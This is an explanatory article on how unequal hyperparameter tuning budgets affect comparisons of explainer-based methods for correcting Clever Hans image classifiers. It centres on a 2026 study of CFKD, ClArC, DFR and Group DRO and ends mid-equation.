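# Hyperparameter tuning budgets in comparisons of explainer-based model-correction methods

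## What correction methods do and what tuning means

Model correction, also called debiasing, means changing an already trained model so that it stops relying on a misleading cue. The usual case is an image classifier that scores well in the laboratory because an irrelevant detail correlates with the right answer. Many correction methods begin with an explainer, a tool that shows what a model's decision depends on, for example with a heatmap over the image. Explainers have their own settings, and some are slow, so researchers comparing correction methods can search widely for good settings for one method and barely at all for another. The final ranking may then reflect search effort as well as merit.

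The misleading cue is a confounder, a feature that correlates with the class label in the data but does not determine it. For example, one pneumonia detector relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. Researchers often call such a model a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the examiner's body language.

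### A classifier that learned the watermark

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately built a faulty classifier. They took photographs from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity faces with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as smiling, and put a watermark in the lower right corner of each. The watermark was bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network of modest size, on 800 of these images to tell smiling from not smiling. Heatmaps showed that the network responded strongly to the watermark and, for some smiling faces, did not respond to the mouth at all.

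A group is all samples that share both a class label and a confounder value, so two classes and two kinds of watermark make four groups. Unsmiling faces with a faint watermark and smiling faces with a bold one each make up 49% of the data. The other two combinations, the minority groups, each make up 1%.

Delzer and Bender kept another 200 images for validation, on which the smile-detection network had an overall accuracy of 94.0%. Their group figures imply that it classified 188 of the 196 majority images correctly and none of the four minority images. The table splits the 188 evenly between the two majority groups, but any other split would give the same averages because the groups are the same size.

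| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not smiling, faint watermark | 98 | 94 | 95.9% |
| Smiling, bold watermark | 98 | 94 | 95.9% |
| Not smiling, bold watermark | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Smiling, faint watermark | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Overall accuracy is 188/200, or 94.0%. Average group accuracy (AGA) is the mean of the accuracies in the separate groups, each group counting equally:

AGA = (95.9 + 95.9 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 48.0%

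Worst group accuracy (WGA) is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Overall accuracy can be high even when WGA is low. A smile classifier that looks only at the watermark would score 98% overall on these 200 images, but its AGA would be 50% and its WGA 0%.

The test results confirm the fault, with the network reaching an AGA of 51.3% and a WGA of 7.3%. Delzer and Bender used 4,850 test images for each of the four groups, so AGA equals overall accuracy. They treat AGA as the main measure of a correction but also report WGA, because the average can rise even when accuracy on the weakest group does not improve.

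### Correction along a concept direction

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC are Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) methods. Their explainer is a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in the model's internal representation that stands for a concept, here the bold watermark.

To compute a CAV, one first picks a layer at which to split the network. The part before the split turns an image into a list of numbers, the activations *a*, and the part after it, the head, turns the activations into a decision. One then records the activations for images of a single class, some with the confounder and some without. The older method fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets and uses its weight vector as the CAV. A newer one, the pattern CAV, divides the covariance between the activations and the confounder labels by the variance of the labels. With yes-or-no labels, this equals the mean activation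 with the confounder minus the mean activation without it.

The two recipes can give different directions. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) points out that the direction that best separates two clouds of points may not be the direction that leads from one cloud to the other. Restricting the data to one class also matters. Across both classes of the watermark data, nearly every image with a bold watermark also shows a smile, so a CAV computed from both classes would blend the two features.

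P-ClArC, short for Projective ClArC, removes the direction from the representation. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, insert an extra step after the chosen layer, which replaces each activation vector *a* by

h(a) = (I − v vᵀ) a + v vᵀ z

Here *I* is the identity matrix, *v* is the CAV scaled to length one, and *z* is the mean activation of images without the confounder. The first term removes the component of *a* along *v*, and the second adds the component of *z* along *v*, which is the same for every image. Multiplying by vᵀ therefore gives vᵀh(a) = vᵀz for any *a*. For example, with v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 4), the activation (6, 5) becomes (1, 5). Because the head now receives the same value along the watermark direction for every image, it cannot use that value to tell the classes apart.

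In the original setting, where the confounder occurs in only one class, P-ClArC needs no retraining. Delzer and Bender, whose confounder occurs in both classes, fine-tuned the head after applying it. They kept the earlier layers fixed because the network could otherwise encode the watermark in a new direction that the projection misses. P-ClArC also assumes that all other concepts are orthogonal to *v*, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. If the direction for smiling overlaps with the watermark's, the projection also removes part of the smile, in every image and every class.

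RR-ClArC, short for Right Reason ClArC, leaves the activations alone and retrains the head. Dreyer and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

L = L_class + λ · L_RR, with L_RR = ( ∇ₐ[ m · f(a) ] · v )²

In this formula, *f(a)* is the head's output, one score per class, and *m* is a list of weights, one per class. The gradient ∇ₐ measures how the weighted output changes when each activation changes slightly. Its product with *v* measures how much the weighted output would change if the image had slightly more watermark. Squaring makes the penalty the same whether the watermark raises or lowers the weighted output. As training drives this term towards zero, the head becomes insensitive to the watermark direction. The layers up to the cut must again stay fixed so that *v* still represents the watermark.

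The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to ordinary accuracy. At λ = 0, the method is plain fine-tuning. Dreyer and colleagues found that raising λ improves accuracy on images with the confounder up to a point, after which the penalty is too strong and accuracy falls overall. The weights *m* can limit a correction to selected classes. In one of their experiments, the model had learned to use a printed timestamp as a cue for the fish class "tench". They removed the timestamp's influence on that class but kept it for "digital clock", where something like a timestamp is a reasonable cue.

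### Correction through counterfactuals

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) corrects a model through its training data. Its explainer produces counterfactuals, which are minimally altered copies of an input that change the model's decision. For example, given an unsmiling face with a faint watermark, the explainer looks for a small, believable change that makes the classifier answer "smiling". It may return the same person with a smile, which is a true counterfactual because the class has actually changed. If it instead keeps the unsmiling mouth and makes the watermark bolder, the result is a false counterfactual. This image shows that the classifier relies on the watermark, and it also supplies an example that the training data lacked, an unsmiling face with a bold watermark.

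Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, set out the procedure as a loop:

1. For each image, generate a counterfactual aimed at the other class.
2. Have a teacher judge whether the class has really changed.
3. Add each false counterfactual to the training data under the original label, here "not smiling".
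4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged data.
5. Measure the feedback accuracy, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

An earlier version, in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023), used another explainer and also added the true counterfactuals under their new label. Delzer and Bender discard the true ones because they tend to fall into groups that are already well represented. In the watermark case, if a classifier relies on the watermark, its prediction changes only when the watermark changes, so an image in which the mouth has changed too ends up in the opposite majority group.

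The teacher can be a person who looks at pairs of pictures and clicks accept or reject. In large experiments, researchers usually substitute an oracle, a second model trained on data in which the confounder and the class are unrelated. A third option is to check automatically whether the altered pixels fall inside a mask marking the relevant part of the image. Oracles and masks both rely on information that someone with a real faulty classifier would rarely have, so in experiments they stand in for an expert's knowledge.

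Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class:

feedback accuracy = accepted counterfactuals / all counterfactuals generated

CFKD uses counterfactuals of the validation images for this. The measure is useful because CFKD does not assume that group labels are available, and AGA cannot be computed without them. The reasoning is that a classifier that has learned to agree with the teacher about what makes a smile will yield counterfactuals in which the smile changes.

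Correction here depends on the quality of the counterfactuals. In their main comparison, Delzer and Bender generated them with the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. SCE needs two auxiliary models before it can start. One is a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noisy images into clean ones and so keeps the search among plausible images. The other is a surrogate, a smoothed copy of the classifier. The original classifier's output tends to have many small bumps, and a search that follows them can flip the decision with a change too faint to see or learn from.

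The search starts from the original image and repeats a cycle of steps. SCE adds noise, runs the image through the diffusion model, and moves it a step in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score for the current class. Next it blocks changes used in earlier counterfactuals of the same image, so that a second counterfactual has to change a different feature. Then it resets parts of the image to their original pixels to confine the change to a few features. The search ends when the original classifier's score falls below a threshold. For *K* counterfactuals of up to *T* steps each, this takes up to K × T forward and backward passes through the diffusion model per image, whereas a CAV needs one pass through the classifier per image.

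### Correction without an explainer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is one of two widely used methods that usually serve as baselines. It assumes that the biased network has learned to detect smiles but that its last layer gives the watermark far too much weight. DFR therefore retrains only the last layer, using a set in which all groups are the same size. The smallest group limits the size of that set. In the watermark data, each minority group has eight training images, so the balanced set has 32. The recommended practice is to build this set from images the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method would start from the same classifier and the same data, and they note that this probably weakened DFR.

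Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) keeps all the data and can change every layer. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all 800 images, which the 16 minority images barely affect. Group DRO instead tries to minimise the loss of the worst group. At each step it computes each group's loss, multiplies it by that group's weight, and raises the weights of groups whose loss has been high. An optional term favours small groups further by adding *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* images, where *C* is a constant. With 392 training images in a majority group and eight in a minority group, this term is seven times as large for the minority group.

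Group DRO can fail if a large network memorises the few minority images, because their training loss is then low even though the network still classifies all other images by the watermark. The standard ways to prevent this are strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and early stopping. Group DRO normally trains a model from scratch, but Delzer and Bender applied it to the already trained, biased network to make it comparable with the other methods.

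### What each method needs

| Method | What it changes | Explainer | Input besides the classifier and its labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-ClArC | The activations after one layer | CAV | Confounder labels for a representative sample of one class |
| RR-ClArC | The layers after the cut | CAV | Confounder labels for a representative sample of one class |
| CFKD | The training data, then the classifier | SCE | A generative model and a teacher |
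| DFR | The last layer | None | Group labels for enough images to fill a balanced set |
| Group DRO | All layers | None | Group labels for all training and validation images |

The table understates the need for labels, because choosing between versions of P-ClArC, RR-ClArC or DFR by their AGA on validation images requires group labels for those images too. When a minority group is empty, DFR and Group DRO have nothing to balance or weight, and a CAV requires at least one class that contains images both with and without the confounder. CFKD can still run because it generates the missing images.

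When images have no confounder labels, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) computes a heatmap for each image and clusters the heatmaps, so that images on which the model used the same cue end up together. A person then inspects the clusters, decides which ones show reliance on the confounder, and gives each image a confounder label accordingly. An image's confounder label and class label together determine its group.

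### The vocabulary of tuning

A setting, or hyperparameter, is a choice fixed before a method runs, such as the layer at which one cuts the network or the value of λ in RR-ClArC. The network's weights are not settings, because training finds them. A configuration is one complete choice of values for all of a method's settings. Trying three layers with four values of λ, and holding everything else constant, gives twelve configurations.

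A trial means running a method once with one configuration and scoring the result. For RR-ClArC, that involves computing the CAV, fine-tuning the head and scoring the corrected network. Repeating the same configuration with a different random seed is another trial, and it can give a different score. The number of training passes, or epochs, makes trials harder to count. Delzer and Bender scored the network after every epoch and kept the best version, so each of their runs included a small search over the number of epochs.

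The tuning budget is the resources a method may use to find its configuration. Trials are the easiest unit to count, but twelve trials of one method can take more computation than a thousand of another, so computing time is often the fairer unit. The budget should also include labels and human effort. In a CFKD run, Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, and an oracle judged them automatically. A human teacher would have to make 4,000 judgements for the same run, and a second configuration of the explainer would produce a new set to judge.

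The selection score is the number used to pick one configuration from those tried. Delzer and Bender used AGA on the validation images for the four methods that need group labels, and feedback accuracy for CFKD.

Tuning requires three separate sets of images. The training split is the material from which a method learns: it supplies the images for the CAV, for DFR's balanced set and for fine-tuning. The validation split supplies the selection score. The test split supplies the figure that goes into the published table, and it should play no part in any choice before that. Dreyer and colleagues followed this order when they fine-tuned on the training set, chose λ on the validation set and measured accuracy on test sets with and without the confounder. In symbols, if *S(c)* is the selection score of configuration *c* on validation data, the researcher picks

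c* = the configuration with the highest S(c) among those tried

and reports the test AGA of the model that c* produced. The budget enters through the words "among those tried". More trials can only raise the best selection score found. The test AGA may or may not rise along with it.

### Explainer settings and correction settings

An explainer-based method has an explainer stage and a correction stage, each with its own settings. For the ClArC methods, the explainer settings are the layer, how to compute the CAV, the class that supplies the images, and whether to average the activations over the image first. In the correction stage, RR-ClArC adds λ, the class weights *m* and the exact form of the penalty. P-ClArC adds almost nothing in that stage, because the layer already chosen for the CAV determines where the projection goes.

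In CFKD, the explainer stage has many more settings to tune than the correction stage. They include the training settings for the diffusion model and the surrogate, the step size, the stopping threshold, the strength of the sparsity mechanism, and the number of counterfactuals per image. The correction stage is ordinary retraining, with choices such as which layers to update, how long to train, and how many rounds of the loop to run.

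This division lets one check an explainer before running any correction. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, pasted the confounder into clean images, recorded how the activations moved, and measured the angle between that movement and the CAV. For SCE, Bender and colleagues counted how often the altered image flipped the classifier's decision. Such checks take less compute than full trials, though a good explanation does not guarantee a good correction. One can also reuse the same CAV with different values of λ, or the same batch of judged counterfactuals with different retraining schedules in the first round of the loop. But changing an explainer setting means computing the explanations again.

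With CFKD, changing the explainer also changes the metric. Feedback accuracy is a share of the counterfactuals that SCE generates, so two configurations with different SCE settings are scored on different images. A higher score could then come from a better classifier or from counterfactuals that are easier to accept. Comparing two retraining schedules under the same SCE settings mostly avoids this problem, although SCE still has to search for new counterfactuals for each retrained classifier.

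DFR and Group DRO avoid these complications only when group labels are available without extra work. If the labels come from SpRAy, someone had to choose a layer for the heatmaps, a number of dimensions for the clustering and a clustering algorithm, and inspect the results. Those choices are explainer settings too, and the effort of making them belongs in the tuning budget of every method that uses the labels.

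## A published comparison in which one method could not be fully tuned

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a comparison of five correction methods, all starting from the same faulty classifiers and the same images. They searched widely for good settings for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, but judged a comparable search for CFKD infeasible and mostly kept the settings that came with its code. CFKD still performed best, so a longer search cannot explain its lead in this study, though its short search may explain its one clear failure. Several other conditions also differed between the methods, some in CFKD's favour and some against it.

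### Five datasets in nine versions

The watermarked smile data are one of nine test cases. Delzer and Bender used five image collections, each with two classes and one known confounder.

| Dataset | Classes | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright red square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Not smiling or smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Not blond or blond | Gender |
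| Camelyon17 | Healthy tissue or breast cancer metastasis | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Primordial or growing ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

They resampled the first four collections into two versions each. The symmetric version has the same 98-to-2 split as the smile data. In the asymmetric version, the confounder splits the first class evenly and the second class 98 to 2. The four groups then make up 25%, 25%, 49% and 1% of the images, so there is one minority group instead of two, and the confounder is a less useful shortcut.

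All eight versions have 1,000 images, like the smile data, so each minority group has only eight images for training and two for validation. Delzer and Bender kept the numbers small because medical data are often scarce and DFR and Group DRO had done well in earlier work with hundreds of minority images.

The Follicles dataset was too small to resample, so the comparison used all 1,507 images unchanged. A follicle counts as growing once it has more than one ring of granulosa cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, so a classifier can do well by judging size. The imbalance is milder here. The smallest group, small growing follicles, has 117 images.

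For each version, Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from random weights for up to 300 epochs and kept the weights from the epoch with the highest overall validation accuracy. They call this uncorrected network the student because in CFKD it learns from a teacher. Relying on the confounder raises overall accuracy, so the students were badly biased, and the one for symmetric Squares had a test WGA of 1.8%. For each version, every method then corrected the same student, so none had a better starting network. But with only one student per version, nobody can tell how much the scores would change with a different starting network.

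### The scores

The table gives AGA on the test images in per cent, with the best score for each version in bold. DFR, Group DRO and the two ClArC methods used the true group labels. The last row is the unweighted average of the published scores over the nine versions.

| Dataset version | Student | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
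| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
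| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Average | 64.7 | **84.1** | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD ranks first on six of the nine versions and second to RR-ClArC on two, asymmetric Squares and symmetric Camelyon17. On asymmetric Camelyon17, DFR is best and CFKD gives no improvement.

Some of these leads are much more reliable than others. CFKD beats the runner-up by 14.9 points on symmetric Squares and by 10.9 on the symmetric smile data. On Follicles, it leads DFR by only 1.2 points. The test set there has about 150 images, so one or two images in the smallest group would account for the difference. RR-ClArC's 0.9-point lead on asymmetric Squares amounts to about 14 of 1,600 test images. The published table has no error bars.

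The results are also less one-sided in WGA, where CFKD ranks first on four versions and RR-ClArC on three. On symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD has the second-best AGA but a WGA of 45.9%, behind RR-ClArC (68.7%), P-ClArC (62.6%) and Group DRO (53.9%). Delzer and Bender treat AGA as decisive because they also used it to select configurations, but a hospital that cares most about its worst-served patients might rank the methods differently.

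### Who got how much tuning

| Method | How Delzer and Bender chose the settings |
|---|---|
| P-ClArC | Grid search over the layer, the CAV recipe, the pooling of activations and the class that supplies the images |
| RR-ClArC | The same grid, extended by λ, the class weights and the form of the penalty |
| Group DRO | Five values of weight decay (the penalty on large weights), other settings from its published code |
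| DFR | One learning rate, no weight decay |
| CFKD | Reference settings, plus a few other configurations |

A grid search tries every combination of the listed values. For the ClArC methods, the search also covered which of the two Camelyon17 hospitals to label as "having the confounder". Neither was the obvious choice, so Delzer and Bender tried both.

They considered a similar search for CFKD infeasible because SCE has many settings and generating counterfactuals takes a lot of computation. They tried "several different hyperparameter configurations" but do not give the number, the datasets, or whether any of them produced a score in the table. CFKD's tuning budget is therefore unknown, though clearly smaller than that of the ClArC methods.

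CFKD's default settings may also suit the conditions of this comparison unusually well. Delzer and Bender took them from the reference code of Bender and colleagues, who introduced the method in a 2023 paper. Whoever set those values presumably knew how CFKD behaved with them on some data, possibly including Follicles, which first appeared in the same paper. Bender, Delzer and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on CFKD, then modelled the other datasets' size and level of correlation on Follicles. DFR and Group DRO have inherited settings too, but from work with far larger minority groups.

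The unequal search favours P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, but by less than the size of the grid suggests, because two validation images per minority group are too few to choose reliably among many configurations. The comparison may therefore understate CFKD's lead over them.

### Why nobody could trace the Camelyon17 failure

On asymmetric Camelyon17, the student's AGA was 75.4% both before and after CFKD, but its WGA fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, so the network did change. On the symmetric version, with images from the same two hospitals, CFKD raised AGA by more than 23 points.

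When a ClArC method fails, a researcher can try another layer or another λ and see whether validation AGA rises. CFKD has more steps, and each attempt takes far more resources, so it helps to identify the faulty step first. Delzer and Bender thought the final retraining was too simple to be a likely cause of failure and suspected the counterfactuals.

Anyone can look at a pair of pictures from the smile data and see whether the mouth or the watermark has changed, but making the same kind of judgement about stained tissue takes a pathologist. Delzer and Bender could see that some counterfactuals altered the cell structure while others mainly shifted the colour cast, as one would expect from a biased student. The changes were often faint, but they were concentrated in the spaces between cells and did not look like the scattered noise of an adversarial example, an image that flips the decision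 without any meaningful change. They saw nothing wrong, but they had no reference for what a good counterfactual of a given tissue image should look like and no reliable way to establish its true class.

Using an oracle as the teacher could not resolve the question either. Bender and colleagues allow an oracle only on the condition that it is correct. They also argue that CFKD tolerates a teacher's mistakes about as well as ordinary supervised learning tolerates wrong labels. That is reassuring if the oracle makes occasional mistakes, but less so if it consistently mislabels a certain kind of altered tissue. Such an oracle would add wrongly labelled images to the training data and also distort feedback accuracy, so the selection score would not reveal the problem.

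Without a diagnosis, Delzer and Bender did not know which setting to change, and a blind search was not feasible. The 75.4% may therefore reflect CFKD's default settings rather than what the method can do on this data. P-ClArC, DFR and Group DRO all reached between 81.0% and 81.8%, so this student could be improved. But RR-ClArC ended at 75.1% after an extensive grid search, so more trials would not necessarily have improved CFKD's result.

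The overall ranking does not depend on the missing search. If better settings had lifted CFKD to 82% here, it would have won seven versions instead of six, and its average would have risen from 84.1% to 84.8%. The missing search matters more to someone who wants to use CFKD on a new medical dataset and needs to know whether a failure like this one can be fixed.

### Other unequal conditions

CFKD's biggest advantage was probably its oracle. Delzer and Bender trained the oracle on a version of each dataset in which all four groups were the same size. They argue that a practitioner would know the subject well enough to classify even minority images by eye. This is plausible for smiles but a stronger assumption for Camelyon17, where Delzer and Bender could not judge the counterfactuals themselves.

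Balanced data are also what DFR needs. Delzer and Bender chose not to give DFR additional images because this would have been unfair to the other methods, yet CFKD benefited from additional images through a teacher trained on them.

Two experiments in the 2025 paper give some idea of what the oracle contributes. In the first, Bender, Delzer and colleagues compared teachers on a Squares dataset with a weaker correlation between class and confounder. A human, an oracle and an automatic check with image masks all improved the student, and the oracle improved it most. A teacher that accepted and rejected at random reduced the student to chance level, so the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge, not from the extra images alone. In the second, they removed the correlation altogether, and CFKD still raised accuracy. They conclude that the teacher must also pass on knowledge about other, unknown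 confounders. Part of CFKD's lead may come from general knowledge of the task that no other method received. RR-ClArC achieved a similar gain in that setting without a teacher, but only after an extensive search.

The true group labels worked in the opposite direction. Bender, Delzer and colleagues argue that perfect labels for the rival methods put CFKD at a disadvantage, since real users seldom have them. The 2026 study partly tests this, because Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps to find the groups. They obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and CFKD was first on four of those. RR-ClArC reacted most strongly to the switch:

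- On the symmetric smile data, it dropped from 68.7% to 57.0%.
- On Follicles, it dropped from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is below the uncorrected student.
- On symmetric Squares, it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%.

RR-ClArC's score rose with slightly worse labels, which suggests that chance also plays a large part in its scores. Still, the true labels clearly inflate the scores of the methods that depend on them, especially on the four versions where SpRAy found nothing usable.

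The lack of held-out data put DFR at a disadvantage. According to Delzer and Bender, the student usually classified all 32 images in the balanced set correctly before DFR began, which left almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the student classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR came second. The explanation fits the symmetric smile data less well. The student's AGA on its own training images was only 55.0%, so DFR had plenty of errors to learn from, but it still reached only 57.5%.

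Delzer and Bender offer a further reason for DFR's weak results on Squares, which is that simple features may be easier to separate in earlier layers, which DFR cannot change. But CFKD also retrained only the last layer in this study, and it took the same Squares student from 51.1% to 94.5%, so the earlier layers evidently carried enough information about the red square. DFR lacked suitable data, so its low score is weak evidence of how well last-layer retraining works when more data are available.

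Group DRO had a similar problem. It had to start from a finished student, and seven of the nine students already classified every training image correctly. Reweighting the groups by their loss has little effect when all the losses are close to zero. Delzer and Bender say this probably explains the method's modest gains. Training with Group DRO from scratch would have shown how much the late start reduced those gains, but it would no longer have corrected the same student.

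Scarce data favoured CFKD, the only one of the five methods that creates new minority images. In the 2025 paper, Bender, Delzer and colleagues varied the number of images for Squares and the smile data. DFR and RR-ClArC failed with few images. They improved faster than CFKD as the number grew, but stayed below it. The small datasets therefore explain only part of CFKD's lead. Delzer and Bender also restricted CFKD to a single round of its loop, partly to limit the difference in computation between methods, though they expected little improvement from further rounds.

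Delzer and Bender, who wrote the 2026 study, also co-wrote the 2025 paper on CFKD, and Bender is the first author of the papers that introduced CFKD and SCE. This is no reason to doubt their results, and they are open about the resources CFKD needs and about its failure. But developers who try a few configurations of their own method will usually choose better ones than someone unfamiliar with it would. Delzer and Bender motivate their study by the lack of extensive independent evaluations of P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD. They provide one for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, but an independent evaluation of CFKD would have to come from another group.

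### The same methods six months earlier

In October 2025, Bender, Delzer and colleagues had already compared these five methods on the same five image datasets, using only the symmetric versions of the first four. They give the strength of the confounder as a correlation of 0.96, which corresponds to two opposite 98-to-2 splits (0.98 − 0.02). CFKD came first on four datasets and RR-ClArC on Camelyon17.

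Most of the 2025 scores reappear unchanged in 2026. The scores for Group DRO, P-ClArC and CFKD match to the decimal on all five datasets, as do the scores for four of the five students. RR-ClArC matches on four datasets and differs by one point on Squares (78.6% in 2025, 79.6% in 2026), perhaps because the later figure averages three configurations that tied on the validation images. Separate training runs rarely agree this closely, so the two papers very probably report many of the same runs. In that case, the 2026 study adds new evidence about CFKD only on the four asymmetric versions, of which CFKD won two.

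DFR is the exception.

| Dataset | Student, 2025 | Student, 2026 | DFR, 2025 | DFR, 2026 | CFKD, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 51.3 | 53.0 | 57.5 | 79.6 |
| Blond | 72.7 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 73.1 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 71.9 | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 83.9 |

The changes nearly cancel out in DFR's average over the five datasets, which is 65.6% in 2025 and 65.7% in 2026, but they affect how DFR compares with other methods on individual datasets. On Blond, DFR is second in 2025, 1.6 points behind CFKD. In 2026, it is 6.0 points behind and barely better than the student. On Camelyon17, CFKD's lead over DFR grows from 6.8 to 15.5 points. On Follicles, DFR moves from last of the five methods to second.

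In their account of the DFR experiments, Delzer and Bender give no reason for the new figures. They say DFR hardly helped on Blond because there were eight images per group. In the 2025 figures, however, DFR gained 4.8 points on the same data, more than any other method except CFKD, so there would have been little need for such an explanation.

The results could differ because of the draw of the balanced set, which contains only eight images from each majority group of 392. They could also differ because of the learning rate, the stopping rule, or the use of held-out images in one of the two papers. The Follicles result is harder to interpret because the student's own score also differs, by 6.6 points. A different student is unlikely to have led to identical scores for the other four methods, so a change in how the student was scored, or an error in one of the tables, seems more likely.

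DFR has almost no settings to tune, yet its score differed by up to 9.4 points between two papers with overlapping authors and the same data. CFKD's lead over the runner-up is smaller than that in four of its six wins in 2026. In the 2025 paper, Bender, Delzer and colleagues repeated the Camelyon17 experiment with UNI, a large pretrained model for pathology images. CFKD again beat DFR, by 2.3 points when they fine-tuned UNI and by 1.6 points when they trained only a linear classifier on top of it. These margins are also small enough that a different implementation of DFR could plausibly have reversed either result.

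## Listing each method's settings, their cost and their effect

The explainer-based methods have far more settings than DFR or Group DRO. To judge whether each method got a fair search, readers need to know how many choices it had, how much work each attempt took, and how much the choices affected the results. A good inventory has one row per setting, listing the values tried, where the final value came from, and the work someone must repeat after changing the setting.

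### Counting configurations for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC

P-ClArC is the easiest place to start, because Delzer and Bender list the values they considered.

| Setting | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | From 0 (the input image) to 12 (the final pooling layer) | 13 |
| Class that supplies the images | Either of the two | 2 |
| CAV recipe | Weights of a linear classifier, or pattern CAV | 2 |
| Pooling of activations | None, maximum or mean | 3 |

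A full grid has 13 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 156 configurations, but some are duplicates. Layer 12 already averages each channel down to a single number, so the three pooling modes give the same result there. That layer therefore contributes four distinct configurations instead of twelve, which reduces the total to 148.

RR-ClArC has the same four settings plus the penalty strength λ, the form of the penalty and the class weights *m*. Delzer and Bender let λ range from 0.1 to 10⁷, which gives nine values at one per power of ten. The penalty can use a squared dot product or a cosine similarity. That gives 156 × 9 × 2 = 2,808 configurations, or 2,664 without the duplicates. Two options for *m*, such as equal weights and random signs, would double the figure.

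These counts are illustrative, because Delzer and Bender give the ranges but not the spacing of λ or the number of runs. A coarser grid over the same ranges could be ten times smaller.

On Camelyon17, choosing which hospital to label as "having the confounder" doubles the number of settings but has a limited effect. Swapping the labels turns the CAV *v* into −*v*. P-ClArC uses *v* only in the product vvᵀ, which is the same for both signs, so it still removes the same direction. Only the reference point *z* changes, which shifts the activations of all images by the same amount. In RR-ClArC with the squared dot product, the swap changes nothing, because squaring discards the sign. Two such runs differ only by chance, so a researcher who has made both can use them to estimate the noise without further runs.

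Delzer and Bender tried few settings for the baselines. For Group DRO, they tried weight decays of 1.0, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, and 0.1 usually worked best. They ran DFR with a single learning rate of 0.01.

The number of epochs also belongs in the inventory, because each run includes a search over it. A Group DRO run of 1,000 epochs produces 1,000 versions of the network to choose from, so five runs can produce 5,000. The 148 P-ClArC configurations, with at most 25 epochs each, produce at most 3,700. By this count, Group DRO had at least as many chances to fit the validation images by luck as P-ClArC did, but these chances are far from independent because neighbouring epochs produce similar networks.

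### The settings inside a counterfactual explainer

CFKD has many more settings, most of which come from SCE. Bender and colleagues describe the algorithm in the paper that introduced SCE but don't include a table of the values they used, so the settings have to be listed by going through the algorithm's steps.

| Part | Settings |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model | Architecture and length of training; amount of noise added; number of denoising steps |
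| Surrogate classifier | Strength of the adversarial training, of MixUp and of label smoothing; activation functions |
| Search | Step size; maximum number of steps; score at which the search stops |
| Sparsity | Weight of the penalty on pixel changes; rule for resetting regions to the original |
| Diversity | Number of counterfactuals per image; rule for blocking earlier changes; number of clusters for the final ranking |
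| Correction | Layers to retrain; learning rate; number of epochs; number of rounds |

The surrogate is trained with three techniques that discourage abrupt changes in its output. Adversarial training adds images with small perturbations designed to mislead the network. MixUp blends pairs of images and their labels, and label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with a slightly lower value. The experimenter must choose the strength of each.

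Suppose a researcher tunes ten of these settings: the amount of noise, the number of denoising steps, the three strengths in the surrogate's training, the step size, the maximum number of steps, the stopping score, the sparsity penalty and the resetting rule. Trying three values for each gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 configurations. Every configuration needs a new batch of 4,000 counterfactuals, so the whole grid needs about 236 million.

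Nobody would run that grid, and a careful inventory can shrink it. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, describe a lighter successor to SCE that replaces the specially trained diffusion model with a large pretrained generator. Its search minimises

L = β · (classification loss) + λ₁ ‖z − z₀‖₁ + λ₂ ‖z − z₀‖₂

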